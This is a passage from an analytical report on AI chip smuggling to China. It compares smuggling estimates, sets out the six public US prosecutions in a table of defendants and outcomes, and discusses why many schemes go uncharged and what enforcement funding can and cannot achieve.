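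Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's, but they are weaker confirmation than they seem because the estimates share data. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst for the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI also took its vendor numbers for that year from CNAS.

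By Epoch AI's figures, the four schemes with US charges in April 2026 involved about 145,000 H100-equivalents. That is 22% of its median estimate, 50% of the low end and 9% of the high end. These quantities are alleged, and the Super Micro indictment specifically places only about a fifth of its servers, by value, in China.

### How a scheme avoids charges

Some schemes escape notice. A Malaysian company that orders servers openly, pays on time and passes an inspection gives nobody much reason to investigate. Until November 2026, BIS usually would not have received a license application from the exporter either.

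Journalists found five of the uncharged schemes in Epoch AI's table: those of the two brokers, Zhou, the merchant and the student. Together these schemes account for about 9,300 chips, or 6% of the total.

A news story can be hard to turn into evidence. One broker gave reporters the name "William", and the article about him is hearsay. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury, but the Justice Department restricts subpoenas of reporters, and some reporters have gone to jail rather than name a source. According to the article, William's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia inspected the site in person. Investigators might do better to pursue that inspection, because Nvidia may still have a record of the address and of who met its staff there.

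Many of the people journalists find are sellers inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024 that counted more than 70 distributors and a *New York Times* report from the next month that found nearly 100 stores. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers may still be violating US law, because ECRA covers selling goods that the seller knows were exported illegally. But prosecutors would gain little by charging them, because the sellers, their stock and their records are all in China, and many have only a few dozen chips to sell.

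Other reported transactions may not be crimes. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether these deals broke the law depends on the date, the buyer and where the chips went next.

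FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) argues that Chinese companies operating in the United States can freely buy the chips there, so prosecutors have to wait for an illegal export. It proposes limiting those purchases and making sellers check their customers more carefully. The limit alone would have done little in two of the known cases, because Ho, one of the two alleged owners of Janford Realtor, is a US citizen and Hsu is a naturalized citizen. Stronger checks would help more, as long as sellers had to find out who the buyer was buying for.

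Even when investigators have a suspect, prosecutors may decide that the evidence is too weak. Under Justice Department policy, they should charge a case only if they expect the admissible evidence to be enough for a conviction. Prosecutors rarely announce that they have turned a case down, so an uncharged scheme may be one they rejected, one they have left to another country for now, as they may have done with Aperia, or one that agents are still investigating.

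Some charges are sealed, so any public count of charges is a minimum. A grand jury indicted Lui on September 29, 2026, and the court unsealed the charges after his arrest two days later, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). Hsu's plea stayed sealed for about two months. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* based its account of Ting-Wei Sun's plea on newly unsealed documents. A court could keep charges sealed for much longer if the suspect lived in Shenzhen and agents were waiting for him to travel abroad.

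### Civil penalties and blacklists

BIS can also handle violations itself. In the year to May 2026, it announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology that went to China illegally, according to Gerut. The $252 million penalty against Applied Materials made up 60% of that total. That case concerned chipmaking equipment, and the Cadence case concerned design software, so the total is little evidence of how BIS handles smuggled AI chips.

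Both were also established companies with money and reputations to lose. Civil penalties can replace prosecution of a real business, but they are a poor substitute when the exporter is a front company like the one in Tampa.

BIS can put a foreign buyer on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company's activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy. This standard is much easier to meet than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and BIS does not need evidence that can be shown to a jury. But listing a company does not send anyone to prison, and the owner can set up another company under a new name.

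A supplier can act on even less evidence. Oreskovic describes Senate testimony in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Refusing to sell can stop a diversion sooner than a prosecution would, but it can also warn the customer that someone is suspicious. Outsiders cannot include a refusal in a count of enforcement actions unless the supplier makes it public.

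CNAS proposes letting private people bring *qui tam* lawsuits, in which they sue a violator on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. The False Claims Act already allows such suits over fraud against the government. If Congress extended them to export controls, a salesperson who knew that their employer was selling chips to fake customers could sue without waiting for BIS to open an investigation. Most of these suits would probably target large US sellers, because a plaintiff gains nothing from a penalty that the defendant cannot pay.

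### Whether more agents would bring more cases

BIS had a total budget of $191 million when CNAS published its paper in June 2025. CNAS put the export enforcement share at $55 million a year and estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in profit from three deals described in the press. Jack Burnham, in CyberScoop, puts federal spending on policing export controls in 2025 at $122 million, a higher figure that may cover more agencies or activities.

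Congress has since approved another $44 million for BIS, along with new enforcement positions and money for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions. Gerut reports that this would double the workforce devoted to export controls, which implies BIS had roughly 540 positions before.

Burnham and CNAS both argue that better funding would improve enforcement. Their argument is most convincing for schemes that nobody has examined yet. An officer in Taipei could visit more of the addresses on export declarations, and an analyst in Washington could look into a new company that suddenly ordered 500 servers. Existing agents may have to ignore such leads when busy with larger cases.

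Hiring more agents would help less after the suspects had been identified, because agents could not make Hong Kong answer a request for bank records or bring Shao to New York. More agents would also send more cases to the Justice Department, and some of those cases would have to wait unless it hired more prosecutors. Neither Burnham nor CNAS estimates how many extra convictions a larger budget would produce.

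David Rybicki, a K&L Gates lawyer who represents companies in these matters, told Gerut that most investigations take years and that current ones may not lead to charges for several more. An agent who joined BIS in 2026 might therefore not see an indictment until 2028 or later. The recent funding increase came too late to explain the cases prosecutors brought in 2025.

### The US cases so far

Federal prosecutors appear to have brought six public cases over AI chip smuggling by December 8, 2026. The table gives the month when the first charges in each case became public.

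| Case | Defendant | In custody or fugitive | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles, August 2025 | Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | Both arrested | ECRA violations | One of them, very probably, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received a year and a day; none public for the other |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa, November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen | Both arrested | ECRA violations, smuggling and money laundering conspiracy | A Tampa man, apparently Ho or Chen, pleaded guilty to export violations |
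| Janford Realtor | Brian Raymond and Cham Li | Both arrested | ECRA violations, smuggling and money laundering conspiracy | None public |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston, December 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Hsu free on bond after the plea | Smuggling and "unlawful export activities" | Both pleaded guilty; no public sentence |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Fanyue Gong | In custody in December 2025 | Conspiracy to smuggle | Pleaded not guilty; trial postponed |
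| Operation Gatekeeper | Benlin Yuan | In custody in December 2025 | Conspiracy to violate ECRA | Pleaded not guilty; trial postponed |
| Super Micro, New York, March 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw | Free on bond | Conspiracies to violate ECRA, smuggle and defraud the United States | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Super Micro | Ting-Wei Sun | Home detention | Four counts, including the same three conspiracies | Pleaded guilty; sentencing in September 2027 |
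| Super Micro | Ruei-Tsang Chang and Shuwei Shao | Both fugitives | The same three conspiracies as Liaw | None |
| Thai front companies, Georgia, March 2026 | Stanley Yi Zheng | In custody in May 2026 | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | None public |
| Thai front companies | Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Both surrendered | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | None public |
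| EarthMade Computer, Los Angeles, October 2026 | Greg Lui | Arrested | Conspiracy to violate ECRA, smuggling and money laundering conspiracy | None public |

The six cases involve 17 people and one company. Four people and the company have pleaded guilty, assuming the Los Angeles defendant is Geng or Yang. Only one sentence is public, and no jury has reached a verdict. Other tallies differ. EconoTimes, for example, counted five cases and 14 defendants on December 1, a week before prosecutors added Shao.

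### Which schemes end in charges

Fifteen of the 17 people were within reach of US authorities, and only Chang and Shao are fugitives. This does not show that people in the United States run most smuggling schemes, because schemes organized abroad may be less likely to lead to charges. Suppose 20 of 100 schemes have organizers in the United States and 80 have organizers abroad. If prosecutors bring charges in half of the first group but only 5% of the second, there will be ten public cases with organizers in the United States and four with organizers abroad. US-based organizers would account for 71% of the cases but only 20% of the schemes.

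Prosecutors rely on texts or chats in the ALX, Houston, Georgia and Super Micro cases, and a smuggler who arranges everything in person is harder to charge. The defendants in the public cases may therefore be more careless than smugglers in general.

A scheme is also easier to charge when investigators can follow a particular shipment. In the EarthMade case, Lui allegedly sent the 27 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. Kovar reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024, which suggests someone was hiding the real buyer.

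The co-conspirator's statement to the Malaysian official is unusually direct evidence of where the servers went. Prosecutors might have trouble using it against Lui unless the co-conspirator testifies, because telling an official where the servers went would not obviously further the conspiracy. But it gave investigators a lead. If the co-conspirator had kept quiet, investigators might have had $176 million in suspicious payments and no evidence that any servers reached China.

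Which cases appear in the record also depends on cooperating insiders like Sun and on suppliers that report suspicious customers, as in the Georgia case. Schemes are less likely to come to light if every participant profits or the seller never checks its customers.

None of the 17 defendants appears to be charged as the company or laboratory that ultimately used the chips. Shao comes closest, but allegedly placed the orders for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to AFP. Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed nor those customers. Kovar's account of the EarthMade case mentions only a "China-based buyer". The cases therefore reveal much more about brokers and front companies than about who in China uses smuggled chips, or for what.

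### Judging scale, routes and deterrence

Convictions are an especially poor measure of how much smuggling takes place. At the start of October 2026, schemes with guilty pleas accounted for about 3,400 chips in Epoch AI's table. On October 8, Sun pleaded guilty in a scheme that allegedly involved 80,000 chips, which raised the total about 25-fold, although the smuggling had allegedly taken place in 2024 and 2025. Convictions could likewise rise in 2027 because of old schemes, new agents or defendants' decisions to cooperate, even if smuggling has fallen by then.

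CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies should directly gather information on the scale of smuggling. That information could cover chips that prosecutors will never be able to trace in court. Much of the agencies' work would probably remain classified, though, and the public might see only a summary.

Counting cases can also give a misleading picture of how chips usually reach China. In four of the six cases, defendants allegedly bought chips through a small US company and shipped them abroad. But Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 83% of the chips in Epoch AI's table, and the buyers in both were companies in Southeast Asia that ordered on the scale of a large data center. CNAS treats these as separate pathways, with shell companies buying small quantities from resellers and cloud companies buying large quantities from manufacturers. The small US companies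 may be overrepresented in court because so many of their records and staff are in the United States.

Malaysia appears in several of the cases, which is good evidence that smugglers have used it but weaker evidence that they use it more than other countries. Investigators and reporters have focused heavily on Malaysia, and chips that travel through a country where nobody checks shipments would not produce a case.

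It is even harder to judge whether prosecutions deter smugglers. Court records don't include people who considered smuggling H100s and decided against it. Few convictions could mean that people are deterred or that smugglers rarely get caught, while many could mean that enforcement is working or that the profits keep drawing people in.

Prices in China may be a better indicator, since brokers would probably charge more if smuggling became riskier. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but its examples vary widely. Zhou reportedly sold about $50 million worth of servers for $103 million, a 106% markup, while Mike's markup was about 28%. Prices also rise when Chinese companies want more chips and fall when they can buy them legally, so a higher price alone would not show that prosecutions had worked.

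The low number of convictions also reflects how recent the cases are. Three of the nine people charged in 2025 have pleaded guilty, compared with one of the eight charged in 2026. Dividing four convictions by 17 defendants gives a rate of 24%, but this counts defendants still awaiting trial as failures to convict. Counting only defendants whose guilt a court has decided gives 100%, which is misleading in the other direction because guilty pleas usually come before trials, so any acquittals would come later.

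Prosecutors could still bring charges over many schemes from the same years. They indicted Lui in September 2026 over conduct that allegedly ended in 2024. The time limit for bringing charges is five years, so no one can fairly count how many schemes from 2023 went unpunished until at least the end of 2028. The same count for 2025 won't be possible until the end of 2030.
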